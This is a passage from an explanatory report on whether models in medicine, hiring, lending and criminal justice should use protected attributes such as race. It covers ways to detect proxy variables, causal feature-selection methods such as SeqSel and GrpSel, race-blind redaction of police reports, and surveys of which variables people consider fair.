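According to Adibi and Sadatsafavi, race was kept in two cases because removing it would reduce accuracy, and the loss would fall disproportionately on underserved groups. Critics reply that race in a surgical model may stand in for unmeasured social conditions. According to the review *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, such predictions may reflect structural inequities rather than a patient's own risk. But a surgeon deciding whether to operate needs to know the risk, whatever its cause.

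The dispute over fracture risk is harder to settle because both sides say they are protecting minority patients. The FRAX calculator estimates the risk of a broken bone, and its US version adjusts for race and ethnicity. *Racial and ethnic difference in the risk of fractures*, a review that pooled earlier studies, found that fracture risk in the United States was 54% lower for Black people than for white people, 45% lower for Asian people and 34% lower for Hispanic people. A calculator that ignored race and ethnicity would therefore tend to overestimate these groups' risk, and some patients would take drugs they did not need. Kanis, Harvey and colleagues (2024), in *Race-specific FRAX models are evidence-based and support equitable care*, set out the International Osteoporosis Foundation's case for keeping the adjustment. The foundation (2024) also warned that the US ratios between groups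 do not apply in other countries.

A task force of the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research had recommended the opposite. It found that the US calculator relies mainly on data from older white women, so it may miss osteoporosis in other patients (ASBMR, 2024). The pooled studies support the foundation's position on average risk. But the task force is right that a low average does not help a doctor find the Black women whose bones are fragile. Finding them requires data on more Black women, which a model that ignores race would also lack.

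### Blinding a hiring model

The same mechanism appears outside medicine. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built models to choose which applicants a large US company should interview for jobs in consulting, finance and data science. A conventional model ranked applicants by their predicted chance of being hired. The other added a bonus for applicants whose prospects were uncertain, so the company could learn about kinds of people it had rarely interviewed. Both models used race, ethnicity and gender.

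The researchers then removed these attributes from the model with the bonus. The share of Black and Hispanic people among the applicants it selected fell from 24% to 14%, still above the 10% share among those human recruiters had chosen. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%, and the white share fell from 33% to 23%. The estimated quality of the selected applicants declined slightly.

One reason was the rank of an applicant's university. The aware model gave a top university less weight for Asian applicants than for others. The blind model had to give it the same weight for everyone, which helped Asian applicants. The other reason was the bonus. In the aware model, being Asian reduced an applicant's bonus because Asian applicants were common in the data, while Black and Hispanic applicants received larger bonuses, which shrank when race was hidden. The published results do not separate the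 two effects, and ordinary hiring software has no such bonus, so another company should not expect the same numbers.

Giving a model applicants' race does not by itself help minority applicants. The conventional model also used race, and only 4.2% of the people it selected were Black or Hispanic, less than half the share among those the recruiters selected. It favored groups with a proven record at the company, and race made those groups easier to identify.

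### Questions that decide a case

A developer should first examine the target, because a model that uses a protected attribute usually follows each group's recorded outcomes more closely than one that doesn't. This helps if the records are sound. Zink and colleagues, for example, counted cancers from surveys, cancer registries and death records, and their result held under other definitions of the outcome. But when the target is a past decision, such as a hospital admission or an arrest, the model can also follow any bias in those decisions more closely. If the developer cannot rule out such bias, race should stay out of the inputs.

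The developer can then test whether a variable means different things in different groups. One way is to compare how often the outcome occurs in each group among people with the same value, such as no reported family history. Another is to add an interaction between the variable and group membership, as Zink and colleagues did, and check whether it improves predictions for people who were not in the training data. Both need a lot of data. Of nearly 54,000 Black participants in the cancer study, only about 3,200 reported a family history, and probably around 50 of those developed cancer. A hospital with 5,000 patients could not run this test for a rare disease. Were and colleagues advise including race only when it can make the model fairer and the developers clearly understand what it represents in the data.

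Whether to include a protected attribute also depends on whether a high score brings help or a burden. Horsfall and colleagues collected estimates of what happens when lung clinics stop using race. Twice as many Black adults would qualify for compensation for damaged lungs, and Black candidates would wait 4.3 fewer days for a lung transplant. But more Black adults would be disqualified from firefighting. In a study of hypothetical cases, American surgeons referred 79% of Black patients for lung cancer surgery when the lung test results were adjusted for race, but only 53% when they weren't, because the patients' lungs then looked too weak for the operation. US workplace rules have long treated employment differently from care. A 1978 federal standard for workers exposed to cotton dust required a race-specific correction to stop employers from rejecting Black applicants over their lung tests.

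How much is at stake depends on whether the help is scarce. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, compared aware and blind predictions for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. The blind predictions were badly calibrated for some groups, yet at least 95% of people would get the same recommendation either way. For the rest, the change mattered little. If treating someone who has the disease is worth 1, and treating anyone costs c, then treating a person with risk r is worth

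r(1 − c) − (1 − r)c = r − c.

Doctors should therefore treat people whose risk is above c, which is 7.5% for statins, a type of heart drug. Suppose a Black patient's true risk is 8.5% and the race-blind model puts it at 7%. The treatment he misses is worth his true risk minus c, which is only 0.085 − 0.075 = 0.01. Now suppose a shortage limits statins to people above 12%. A patient with a true risk of 14% whom the race-blind model puts at 11% loses 0.14 − 0.075 = 0.065, more than six times as much.

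The researchers estimated that a race-blind model for heart disease gave 388 units of benefit per 10,000 people under normal conditions, and that using race added 2 more. When only the riskiest quarter could get statins, using race added about 80 per 10,000 for Black patients. These estimates assume that the models that use race are correct. The researchers also averaged those models' predictions to get the race-blind ones instead of training new models, so a properly trained race-blind model with other useful variables might do better. Even so, race seems to matter much more for rationing treatment than for advice that a patient can discuss with a doctor.

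Finally, the developer should ask whether race or sex stands in for a measurable cause. The 2018 version of UTICalc, a calculator for urinary tract infections in small children with fever, treated Black children as lower-risk. In 2022 its developers replaced race with whether the fever had lasted at least 48 hours and whether the child had had a urinary tract infection before. The calculator still caught about 95% of infections. It also groups girls with uncircumcised boys and separates both from circumcised boys, so it uses a more specific physical difference than sex alone.

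*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions. Of 112 Black children, 27 gained a recommendation for a catheter to collect urine and 7 lost one. Of 180 other children, 8 gained the recommendation and 35 lost it. The chance of identifying an infection became more similar for Black children and other children, but expected outcomes hardly changed. The paper based the value of each outcome on what insurers or patients might pay, which poorly reflects a child's discomfort or a parent's worry.

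Replacements for race have worked less well in predicting heart disease. When the American Heart Association dropped race from its PREVENT equations, it offered the option of including an index of deprivation in the patient's zip code. The index describes everyone in the zip code, so it may not reflect a particular patient's circumstances. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* reports that the new equations reduced eligibility for statins most among Black patients, and that the index offset only part of this. Some of the reduction may be justified, since earlier equations overestimated risk for most patients.

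*Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* keeps race in its model because it estimates that removing race would understate a typical Black patient's risk by about 3 percentage points. The rate of heart problems in its data was 35.9% for Black patients and 20.7% for white patients. When a measured cause of such a difference predicts as well as race does, it is the best choice. When it doesn't, the developer has to decide whether the benefits of leaving race out are worth the remaining error.

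### Keeping the attribute only for testing

A hospital can leave race out of a model and keep it for testing, just as the European lender holds data on ethnic origin only to measure gaps between groups. Licoppe and colleagues suggest that race may be better suited to testing than to prediction.

After hospitals adopted kidney-function equations without race, the US transplant network required them to find Black patients whom the old equation had disadvantaged and correct their waiting times (*Bias in medical AI*). Hospitals could not have identified these patients without records of race.

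In 2020, UTICalc's developers tried a compromise: they kept race in the model but added an alert for cases in which race had decided the recommendation. The alert gave doctors a chance to overrule the calculator, but it also left them to decide for each child whether race should count, which the developers had not settled.

Testing depends on how well an institution records the attribute. Were and colleagues note that US administrative databases are more often wrong about the race of people who are not white, and that data quality can depend on whether people report their own race or staff record it for them. In the Boston emergency data, the researchers sorted 33 entries into five groups by the first word of each entry, which may have misplaced people with more than one background. Such errors mix the groups and can make a disparity look smaller than it is.

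## Finding variables that stand in for a protected attribute and deciding which may stay

A lender that leaves race or sex out of a model but keeps the data for testing can measure how well the other variables predict race or sex. They often do so well enough to bring back part of the gap between groups that the lender tried to remove.

Suppose two groups of equal size apply for loans. In group A 90% of people repay, and in group B 70%. The north of the city is home to 80% of group A and 20% of group B, and everyone else lives in the south. Neighborhood has no effect of its own, so members of group A repay at 90% in both areas and members of group B at 70%. A model that receives only neighborhood learns the average for each area:

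North: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%

South: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 70% = 74%

The average prediction for group A is then 0.8 × 86% + 0.2 × 74% = 83.6%, and for group B it is 76.4%. The averages again differ, by 7.2 percentage points, even though group membership was never an input to the model. The model also misjudges people who live among the other group. It predicts a 74% chance of repaying for a member of group A in the south, when the true figure is 90%.

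A model that received both group membership and neighborhood would give no weight to neighborhood, which predicts nothing once the group is known. UMass' *How to train models that do not propagate discrimination?* shows the same shift with a company that trains a model on past hiring decisions that depended partly on race. When the company drops race from the inputs, the model starts to give weight to whether applicants attended a public or a private college, because college type is associated with race.

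Now the lender adds each applicant's phone company. One company serves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, and within each group, phone company is unrelated to neighborhood. The table shows 1,000 people from each group.

| Lives in the north, uses that company | Group A | Group B | Predicted repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 640 | 40 | 88.8% |
| One of the two | 320 | 320 | 80.0% |
| Neither | 40 | 640 | 71.2% |

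The gap between the groups' average predictions grows to 10.6 points. A third proxy of the same kind would raise it to 13.2, and with enough of them it would approach the full 20.

A lender has to check variables jointly, because testing neighborhood and phone company separately would show a gap of 7.2 points for each and could miss the larger gap they produce together. As an extreme example, suppose half of each group lives in the north and half of each group uses a certain bank, but group A's customers of that bank all live in the north and group B's all live in the south. Neither variable alone helps predict a person's group, but the two together identify it with certainty. Duplicate variables create the opposite problem. If a model receives both neighborhood and school district, and the two have the same borders, dropping only one changes nothing.

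### Predicting the protected attribute

The basic test for proxies is to try to predict the protected attribute from the candidate variables. It has five steps:

1. Collect records of people whose group is known, and set some of them aside.
2. Train a model to predict the group from all the candidate variables together.
3. Compute its AUC on the records set aside. The higher it is, the better the variables reveal a person's group.
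4. Drop one variable, retrain, and note how far the AUC falls. Put the variable back and repeat this for each of the others.
5. Drop variables in sets that share an origin, such as everything about location or everything about language, and retrain each time.

In the invented example, neighborhood alone gives an AUC of 0.80, and neighborhood and phone company together give 0.90.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured this AUC for eight combinations of dataset and protected attribute. It ranged from 0.68 for race in a sample of US census data on employment to 0.998 for sex in chest X-rays. They also tested how strong proxies affect a model when the recorded outcomes are biased. In an income dataset where the AUC for sex was 0.93, they relabeled 20% of the high-earning women in the training data as low earners. The gap between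 the shares of high-earning men and women that the model correctly identified grew from 8 to 21 percentage points, with women identified less often. When they made the equivalent change to the employment data, where race is hard to predict, the gap between racial groups stayed at 5 points.

A model can learn the false labels as a real pattern among women if its inputs include strong proxies for sex. Weak proxies don't separate the groups well enough for this, so the model spreads the error over both. Searching for proxies is therefore most urgent when the target, such as arrests or past hiring decisions, may already be biased against a group.

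Ceccon and colleagues give no AUC above which a set of variables becomes unacceptable. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, proposes that if two models predict repayment equally well, the lender should use the one whose variables have less total power to stand in for race. Lenders have no such rule today for models that differ in accuracy, though Fagan suggests that lawmakers could develop caps on proxy power over time.

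A high AUC shows that a model could reconstruct the protected attribute, but not that it does. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), which deals with direct discrimination by algorithms, therefore proposes separate tests for "proxy capacity" and "proxy use." A lender can get some evidence of use by retraining its loan model without the suspect variables and checking whether its predictions for the groups move closer together.

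### Proxies that an average can hide

AUC and correlation describe a variable's average link with a group, so both can be low even when a rare value strongly predicts membership in the group. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) describes a simulation of a yes-or-no variable that was "yes" for 1% of people. In one version, 92% of those people belonged to a group that made up 20% of the population, but the variable's AUC was only 0.51 and its correlation with the group was 0.19.

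Sharma's test looks for the most revealing value, or range of values, instead. It flags a variable if the group's share among people with that value reaches

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's share of everyone and B is how many times the value must multiply the odds of membership. With B = 19, the threshold is 83% for a group that makes up 20% of the population and 37% for one that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of, say, 95% would demand far stronger evidence for small groups. In a US census dataset, one common measure of association rated birth in the United States as a stronger sign that someone was Asian or a Pacific Islander than birth in Vietnam, because so few people in the data were born there. Sharma's test flagged Vietnam.

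The test examines one variable at a time, so it would miss the bank and the neighborhood in the extreme case above. It complements the joint AUC but cannot replace it. The lender also has to choose B. The online lender Upstart, which employs Sharma, funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

Both tests are harder to use when a lender has to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses. Suppose the estimate is 0.9 for every member of a group and 0.1 for everyone else. A set of applicants that is 95% group members would appear to be 86%, and may fall below the threshold. The lender also cannot use address-based estimates to test fairly whether postal code is a proxy, because postal code helped to produce them.

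### How much race remains in a redacted police report

California's rule on race-blind charging decisions is a large test of removing proxies. It requires prosecutors' offices to remove names, mentions of race or ethnicity, and descriptions of skin color from police reports. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, evaluated bc2, a program they developed to do this with a language model. bc2 also removes details that the law doesn't require it to remove, including addresses, neighborhoods, businesses, landmarks, hairstyles and eye color. Prosecutors used it in at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

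The researchers gathered 1,445 police reports from around the country that stated the race of a single arrested person. A language model scored each report on dozens of possible clues, such as names, places, clothing and vehicles. The researchers trained models to predict whether the person was non-white, each time leaving out the clues that a given level of redaction would remove. They calculated the AUC within each county and averaged the results, because prosecutors know which county they work in.

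| Information available | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Full report | 0.821 |
| What remains after the redaction that the law requires | 0.702 |
| What remains after bc2's redaction | 0.627 |
| Only county demographics, alleged offenses and basic features of the text | 0.529 |

Redaction can't bring the AUC below the value in the last row, because a prosecutor needs to know the alleged offense. The required redaction leaves the AUC 0.173 above that value, and bc2's extra redactions remove about 43% of that gap. Most of the extra redactions target location, one of the better-known proxies for race, which the legislature overlooked when it left addresses in the file.

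These figures assume that each redaction removes everything it targets. In a separate check, 3.3% of the reports that bc2 had processed still contained a detail that the law requires it to remove. The 95% confidence intervals for the legal standard (0.659 to 0.726) and bc2 (0.579 to 0.664) also overlap slightly. A language model may also use different clues from an experienced prosecutor.

When the researchers replaced the scored clues with a general numerical summary of each full report, the AUC was only 0.673, even though the reports still contained all the names and descriptions. They attribute this to the small sample. A low AUC can therefore mean that the test was too weak to find the proxies, so a developer should try more than one kind of model before trusting a low result.

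Walia and colleagues chose to leave in some clues to race. For example, they kept victims' words, which may be in African-American Vernacular English, because prosecutors need to read what victims said.

### Why correlation cannot settle the matter

Lenders face the same difficulty, because many variables that predict repayment also differ between groups. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* notes that withholding every such variable often removes criteria relevant to the decision.

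Suppose the lender in the first example considers applicants' debts instead of their neighborhood. The split is the same, with 80% of group A and 20% of group B having low debts, but debts do affect repayment. In both groups, about 97% of people with low debts repay, compared with about 63% of people with high debts, which again produces overall rates of 90% and 70%. Debts predict group membership exactly as well as neighborhood did, with an AUC of 0.80, and a model that uses them predicts a larger gap between the groups, 20 points instead of 7.2. Yet its predictions are accurate for both groups at each level of debt, while the neighborhood model was wrong about almost everyone.

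Adding group membership to a test model separates the two cases, because the weight on neighborhood falls to zero while the weight on debts does not change. Sharma cites a Federal Reserve definition based on this difference, under which a variable is a proxy only if it predicts the target solely through its link with a group. This check is useful but not sufficient, because a variable can have a real effect and still be unacceptable, for instance if group B has high debts because lenders used to charge its members more.

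American lenders have handled this by combining statistics with judgment. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors. They heard that many institutions look for variables that correlate strongly with a protected attribute and also ask whether each variable has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. One regulator described "green and yellow and red lists for variables." Red variables cannot be used in a model, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible relationship to credit. Lenders and regulators have generally accepted credit scores, even though the scores differ between racial groups.

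### Causal graphs and admissible variables

A causal graph is a way of writing down such judgments so that others can examine them. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one to another means that the first influences the second. For a loan, part of the graph might look like this:

race → loan length → default

race → neighborhood → default

Race can affect default along either path. If the lender compares only people with the same loan length, the upper path can no longer produce a difference between racial groups, because loan length does not vary among them. Statisticians call this blocking the path. The lower path stays open until the lender also holds neighborhood fixed.

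Someone then has to decide which of these paths are acceptable. A variable is admissible if that person judges that a protected attribute may influence the prediction through it. *Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez et al., 2019) illustrates this with graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted 44.3% of the men who applied and 34.6% of the women. But women tended to apply to departments that rejected a larger share of applicants, and within departments admissions slightly favored women. If choice of department is admissible, the overall gap is not evidence of discrimination by the admissions committees. Someone who thinks the university unfairly kept departments popular with women small would not accept that choice as admissible, and people cannot settle this disagreement using the admissions figures.

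*Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) points out that this approach requires only dividing the variables into admissible and inadmissible ones. Many other causal methods need a complete causal graph, which nobody has for a real lender.

### Selecting variables with SeqSel

Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, turned this idea into a method for choosing input variables. Let S be the protected attributes, A the admissible variables and Y′ the model's prediction. They call a model causally fair if, for every prediction y and every set of admissible values a, the probability

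Pr(Y′ = y | do(S = s, A = a))

is the same whatever value s takes. The expression do(S = s, A = a) means setting the attributes to those values, as in an imaginary experiment, instead of picking out people who already have them. In the loan example, if everyone had to take a five-year loan, changing applicants' race would have to leave the spread of predictions the same.

No lender can run that experiment, so Galhotra and colleagues give a sufficient condition that records can show:

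I(Y′; S | A) = 0.

This conditional mutual information is zero if the prediction is statistically independent of race among people with the same values of the admissible variables. If loan length is the only admissible variable, for example, a lender could check whether Black and white applicants have the same distribution of risk scores at each loan length.

The method, called SeqSel, starts with the admissible variables and tests every other candidate X in two phases. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of," and Y is the recorded target.

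- Phase one keeps X if X ⊥ S | A′ for at least one subset A′ of the admissible variables, including the empty set. Call the variables it keeps C₁.
- Phase two returns to the rejected variables and keeps X if X ⊥ Y | A ∪ C₁.

Phase one accepts a variable if it carries no information about race beyond what some of the admissible variables already explain. Phase two accepts a variable that carries such information if it does not help predict repayment once the model has the variables already accepted. The table applies both phases to invented candidate variables for a loan model in which only loan length is admissible.

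| Candidate | What the tests find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the month on which the person applied | Unrelated to race | Keep in phase one |
| Number of payments | Related to race only through loan length | Keep in phase one |
| Language of the bank's letters | Related to race, but adds nothing about repayment | Keep in phase two |
| Neighborhood | Related to race and adds information about repayment | Drop |

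A cautious lender should stop after phase one. Accepting the language of letters is safe only if the finished model makes the best possible use of its data and therefore ignores that variable. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge this condition, but they found that some phase-two variables contributed to their own models' predictions. They treat this as a practical benefit, though it means that variables known to carry information about the protected attribute were affecting people's scores. By the method's own logic, leaving out the phase-two variables loses nothing, because they add nothing to an ideal model.

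### What group testing saves

SeqSel tests candidates one at a time, and in phase one it may have to try every subset of the admissible variables for each candidate. With four admissible variables, there are 16 subsets. A faster version, GrpSel, tests candidates in groups. If a group is independent of race, GrpSel accepts all of it. If not, it splits the group in half at random and tests each half.

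Suppose one of 64 candidates is a proxy and each pool needs a single test. SeqSel then needs 64 tests, while GrpSel needs 13, one for the full pool and two at each of six rounds of splitting. The saving disappears when many candidates are proxies, because most pools then fail.

Fewer tests also mean fewer false alarms. On simulated data with 1,000 records and 1,000 variables, SeqSel wrongly dropped about 47 variables that had no link with the protected attribute, while GrpSel dropped fewer than five.

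### Results on real data

Galhotra and colleagues tested both versions on four public datasets, using one dataset twice with different admissible variables. The "link" columns give the conditional mutual information with the protected attribute, first for the recorded outcomes and then for the predictions of a model that used GrpSel's variables.

| Data and protected attribute | Link in outcomes | Link in predictions | SeqSel tests | GrpSel tests |
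|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits, race (one admissible variable) | 0.015 | 0.0 | 343 | 247 |
| Hospital visits, race (two admissible variables) | 0.014 | 0.0 | 420 | 390 |
| German credit, age | 0.018 | 0.002 | 525 | 81 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.01 | 0.0 | 257 | 83 |
| US incomes, sex | 0.03 | 0.01 | 125 | 23 |

Models that used every variable were the most accurate but had the largest differences in error rates between groups. Models that used only the admissible variables had small differences but low accuracy. SeqSel and GrpSel kept the differences small with little loss of accuracy. They also produced fairer models than simply dropping the strongest predictors of the protected attribute, which missed some of the proxies. Relying on the AUC test alone to decide what to remove is therefore risky.

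The zeros in the table are weaker evidence of fairness than they appear. For COMPAS, the admissible variables were age, number of prior convictions and severity of the charge, so a zero means that the predictions are unrelated to race among defendants who match on all three. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, prior convictions carry that difference into the predictions, and the measure does not count it. The researchers note that the link between admissible variables and race affected the fairness of the COMPAS model.

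### When the tests give the wrong answer

SeqSel assumes faithfulness, meaning that every causal connection in the graph shows up as a statistical one in the data. The neighborhood and the bank that together identified a person's group break this assumption. Each is independent of the group when tested alone, so SeqSel keeps both. GrpSel also keeps both, because even if it detects that the pair reveals the group, it then splits the pair and tests each variable separately. A developer can catch this error by running the joint AUC test on the selected variables.

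The independence tests also become too lenient when the dataset is small. Suppose a lender has records on 800 people, 40 of them from a minority. Eight of the 40 (20%) have a certain type of account, compared with 76 of the other 760 (10%). The account type is twice as common in the minority, but the p-value is about 0.04. Galhotra and colleagues by default treat two variables as related only if the p-value is below 0.01, so the account type would pass as independent. A stricter threshold lets more proxies through here, although it usually protects researchers from false claims.

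SeqSel can also be too strict. It drops some safe variables because only an experiment in which someone sets the admissible variables could show that they are safe. Dropping them reduces accuracy somewhat but does not harm fairness.

### The list that people have to write

The list of admissible variables matters more than any of these problems. Galhotra and colleagues leave the list to the user, and explain that loan type and length are generally admissible because they reflect an applicant's preferences. Even this is disputable, because an applicant may pick a seven-year loan more out of need than preference if the payments on a three-year loan would be too high.

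Ling, Xu and colleagues (2023) object that the method has no clear criteria for the list, and show that a variable can switch from unfair to fair when the user declares a different variable admissible. In the first example's two neighborhoods, suppose 30% of people in the north and 70% of people in the south have a long commute, regardless of group. Because more of group B lives in the south, 62% of group B has a long commute, compared with 38% of group A.

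If neighborhood is not on the list, SeqSel drops commuting time because it is related to the group and helps predict repayment. If the lender adds neighborhood to the list, SeqSel keeps commuting time because it now compares people within each area, where both groups have the same commutes. It also keeps neighborhood, and the model that predicted 86% for the north and 74% for the south now counts as causally fair because it treats everyone in the same area alike. The lender has changed only the list, and the 7.2-point gap remains.

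Ling and colleagues try to do without the list. Their method, FairCFS, finds the variables most directly connected to the target and those most directly connected to the protected attribute. It keeps any variable in the first set that is independent of the protected attribute once some variables in the second set are held fixed. On several datasets, a simple regression model was less accurate with FairCFS than with methods that ignore fairness (about 57% versus 68% on COMPAS, and about 70% versus 73% on German credit). On others, accuracy hardly changed.

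FairCFS still relies on a decision about which variables are acceptable, but nobody states it openly. In the example, neighborhood is directly connected to the group, so FairCFS would hold it fixed and accept commuting time, as SeqSel does when a lender declares neighborhood admissible. A model that used only commuting time would still predict a gap of about 1.2 points between the groups. A written list of admissible variables is better because an applicant or a regulator can read it and disagree.

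### What to do with a proxy

The simplest way to handle a proxy is to drop it. This suits a variable like neighborhood in the first example, which predicts repayment only because it reveals the group. The developer should then rerun the AUC test, since another variable, such as school district, may carry the same information.

If a variable stands in for a cause that the institution can measure, it is better to replace the variable with that measurement. Postal code might predict car insurance claims because some areas have more traffic, and in that case the insurer could ask how far and when a customer drives. UTICalc's developers made this kind of change when they replaced race with the length of a child's fever and any earlier infections. A replacement needs the same tests as the original because it may also differ between groups, as driving distance might.

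Coarsening a variable keeps some of its information. Sharma gives the example of length of credit history, which helps predict repayment but can reveal age. Someone with 40 years of credit history is probably at least 58. If the lender records everything above ten years as "ten or more," it can still recognize new borrowers but can no longer tell a 40-year-old from a 70-year-old. The charging program coarsens location by removing the street and leaving the county. Coarsening works when the details that reveal the protected attribute are not the ones that help prediction. It would not work for credit history if the main difference in risk were between 20 and 40 years. Even after coarsening, very short histories still suggest that a borrower is young.

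Sharma also proposes a more complex adjustment, in which an algorithm uses a person's other variables to shift the value of the proxy. In a test on Californian census data, very low education suggested that someone belonged to the census category "some other race." Dropping education lowered the AUC for predicting high incomes from 0.896 to 0.887. With one adjusted version, the group made up at most 16% of any education band, down from 29%, and education kept about three-quarters of its contribution to the AUC. But a lender that used this method would judge applicants on an education level that is not theirs, and would struggle to explain a refusal to them.

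Developers can also keep a variable by changing how the model learns its weight. UMass describes a method that trains a model with the protected attribute and then averages its predictions over the groups, so that the finished model does not need to know anyone's group. In the first example, the trained model predicts 90% for group A and 70% for group B in both areas, and the average is 80% for everyone, so neighborhood no longer has any influence. In the example with debts, the averaged model still predicts about 97% for people with low debts and 63% for the rest. The method removes the weight that a variable gains by standing in for a group and keeps the weight that comes from its own relation to the outcome. However, Sharma warns that the law has not clearly settled whether developers may use protected attributes this way during training. The method also treats the recorded target as correct,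 so it would preserve the influence of a variable that predicts biased arrests. Other algorithms explicitly trade accuracy against disparity when choosing variables.

The remaining option is to keep the proxy and give a reason. For debts, the reason could be that payments on existing loans leave less money for a new one, that debts predict repayment within both groups, and that no variable that reveals less about group membership predicts it equally well. A higher AUC is not enough, because neighborhood improved the predictions too. The lender should also explain why it accepts the differences in debt between the groups, in terms that an applicant from group B could dispute. Such a reason may also legally justify using a neutral variable that puts one group at a disadvantage.

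## Asking people which variables are fair to use

A lender that keeps a disputed variable and gives a reason can ask people whether they accept it. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, turned such answers into a measure. They argue that people judge a variable partly by things that a dataset does not record:

- whether the person chose it, as with past offenses but not age or race
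- whether anyone can establish it reliably, which is easier for past bankruptcies than for opinions about bankruptcy
- whether using it invades the person's privacy
- whether it is relevant, meaning causally related to the outcome

A data table might list a defendant's own arrests in one column and his father's in another. The table doesn't show that the defendant had no control over his father's arrests, but anyone who reads the column headings knows it. The researchers therefore asked people whether each variable was fair to use, and deliberately left "fair" undefined.

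### How to calculate process fairness

The researchers call their measure process fairness. Let U be everyone surveyed, and let U₁ be the people who accept the first variable, U₂ those who accept the second, and so on. The process fairness of a set of n variables is

|U₁ ∩ U₂ ∩ … ∩ Uₙ| / |U|.

The numerator counts the people who accept all n variables.

Suppose 100 people judge three variables, and 80 of them accept each one. If the same 20 people reject all three, process fairness is 80%. If a different 20 people reject each variable, only 40 people accept all three, so process fairness is 40%. If the objections are unrelated, process fairness is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A survey therefore has to ask the same people about every variable, because separate percentages don't show how much the objectors overlap.

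Long lists of variables score low on this measure. If 99% of people accepted each of the 315 variables in Rotterdam's welfare model, and objections to different variables were unrelated, only about 4% would accept the whole list. The measure also doesn't account for how much a variable affects the predictions, so an objection to a variable with almost no weight counts as much as one to the most important variable. And once a model includes one widely rejected variable, adding another lowers the score only slightly, because many of the people who would reject the second already reject the model.

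People may change their minds about a variable when they learn what it does, so the researchers defined two variants. In the first, if a variable makes the model more accurate, U₁ becomes the people who would accept the variable on that condition. In the second, if a variable increases the disparity between groups, U₁ becomes the people who would accept it despite that increase.

Both variants depend on which models the developer compares. The 2018 study compared a model that used only the variable in question with a model that used no variables. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (2016), compared the full model with one that lacked only that variable. If two useful variables carry the same information, each improves accuracy under the 2018 test, but neither does under the 2016 test.

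### Which variables people accepted

For the 2016 paper, 100 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged whether nine variables from the COMPAS data were fair to use in predicting if a defendant would reoffend. The table shows the share who called each one fair.

| Variable | No effect mentioned | If it makes Black people more likely to be rated high-risk | If it makes the prediction more accurate |
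|---|---|---|---|
| Prior offenses | 95% | 83% | 93% |
| Description of the charge | 86% | 71% | 92% |
| Degree of the charge | 85% | 69% | 91% |
| Juvenile felonies | 74% | 61% | 80% |
| Juvenile misdemeanors | 65% | 53% | 71% |
| Other juvenile offenses | 63% | 52% | 69% |
| Age | 44% | 32% | 61% |
| Gender | 26% | 24% | 55% |
| Race | 21% | 17% | 42% |

The 2018 study collected judgments from 200 workers for each variable and found the same pattern. It also covered the use of 30 variables from the New York police department's street-stop records to predict whether a person carried an illegal weapon. Workers rated suspicion of a violent crime as fairer to use than "acting furtively," and both as fairer than sex or race. They made an exception for fitting a suspect's description, which they accepted even though people do not choose their looks.

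The percentages depend on who answers and how the question is worded. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, only 6% of participants would let a model use race. The ranking of the variables seems steadier, since it hardly changed across the three questions in the 2016 survey.

### What acceptance costs in accuracy

The researchers trained a separate model on each of the 512 possible subsets of the nine COMPAS variables. In the 2016 results, a model with no variables was right 55.6% of the time. A model using only prior offenses was right 63.0% of the time, and 95% of respondents accepted it. The most accurate model reached 68.1%, but it used age, gender and race along with prior and juvenile offenses, and only 12% accepted it. The widely accepted model would make about 50 more wrong predictions per 1,000 defendants than the most accurate one.

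Much of this loss in accuracy comes from excluding age. In the 2018 study, the best model that most people accepted used charges, prior offenses and juvenile felonies. When the researchers allowed a model that 55% of respondents would reject, the best model used prior offenses and age instead, and it was much more accurate. Adding more variables improved accuracy only a little further.

The police stop data had 30 variables, which would have required more than a billion models, so the researchers kept the 16 most informative and trained 65,536 models. Accuracy again fell as acceptance rose, more clearly than in the COMPAS data.

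They also measured the disparity between white and non-white people in each model's errors:

|FPR(white) − FPR(non-white)| + |FNR(white) − FNR(non-white)|,

where FPR is the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate. In both datasets, every model with high process fairness had a low disparity. The reverse was not true, since the most accurate COMPAS model also had a fairly low disparity although few people accepted it.

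Grgić-Hlača and colleagues do not expect the link between accepted variables and low disparity to hold everywhere. In these datasets, the variables that people accepted happened to reveal little about race. In lending, most people might accept income and existing debts, but both can differ widely between groups. The link also results partly from how acceptance and disparity are measured. A model with no variables has no disparity and nothing for anyone to reject, so models with few variables tend to do well on both measures. An institution that consults people about variables therefore still has to measure disparities itself.

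### Why people disagree

Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked 576 Americans whether it was fair to use each of ten topics from the COMPAS questionnaire. Of the 196 crowd workers among them, 95% considered it fair to use current charges and 68% substance abuse, but only 46% said the same of personality, 26% of the criminal history of family and friends, and 21% of education and behavior at school. None of the ten topics is a protected attribute, so a list of variables that satisfies discrimination law can still include many that people consider unfair.

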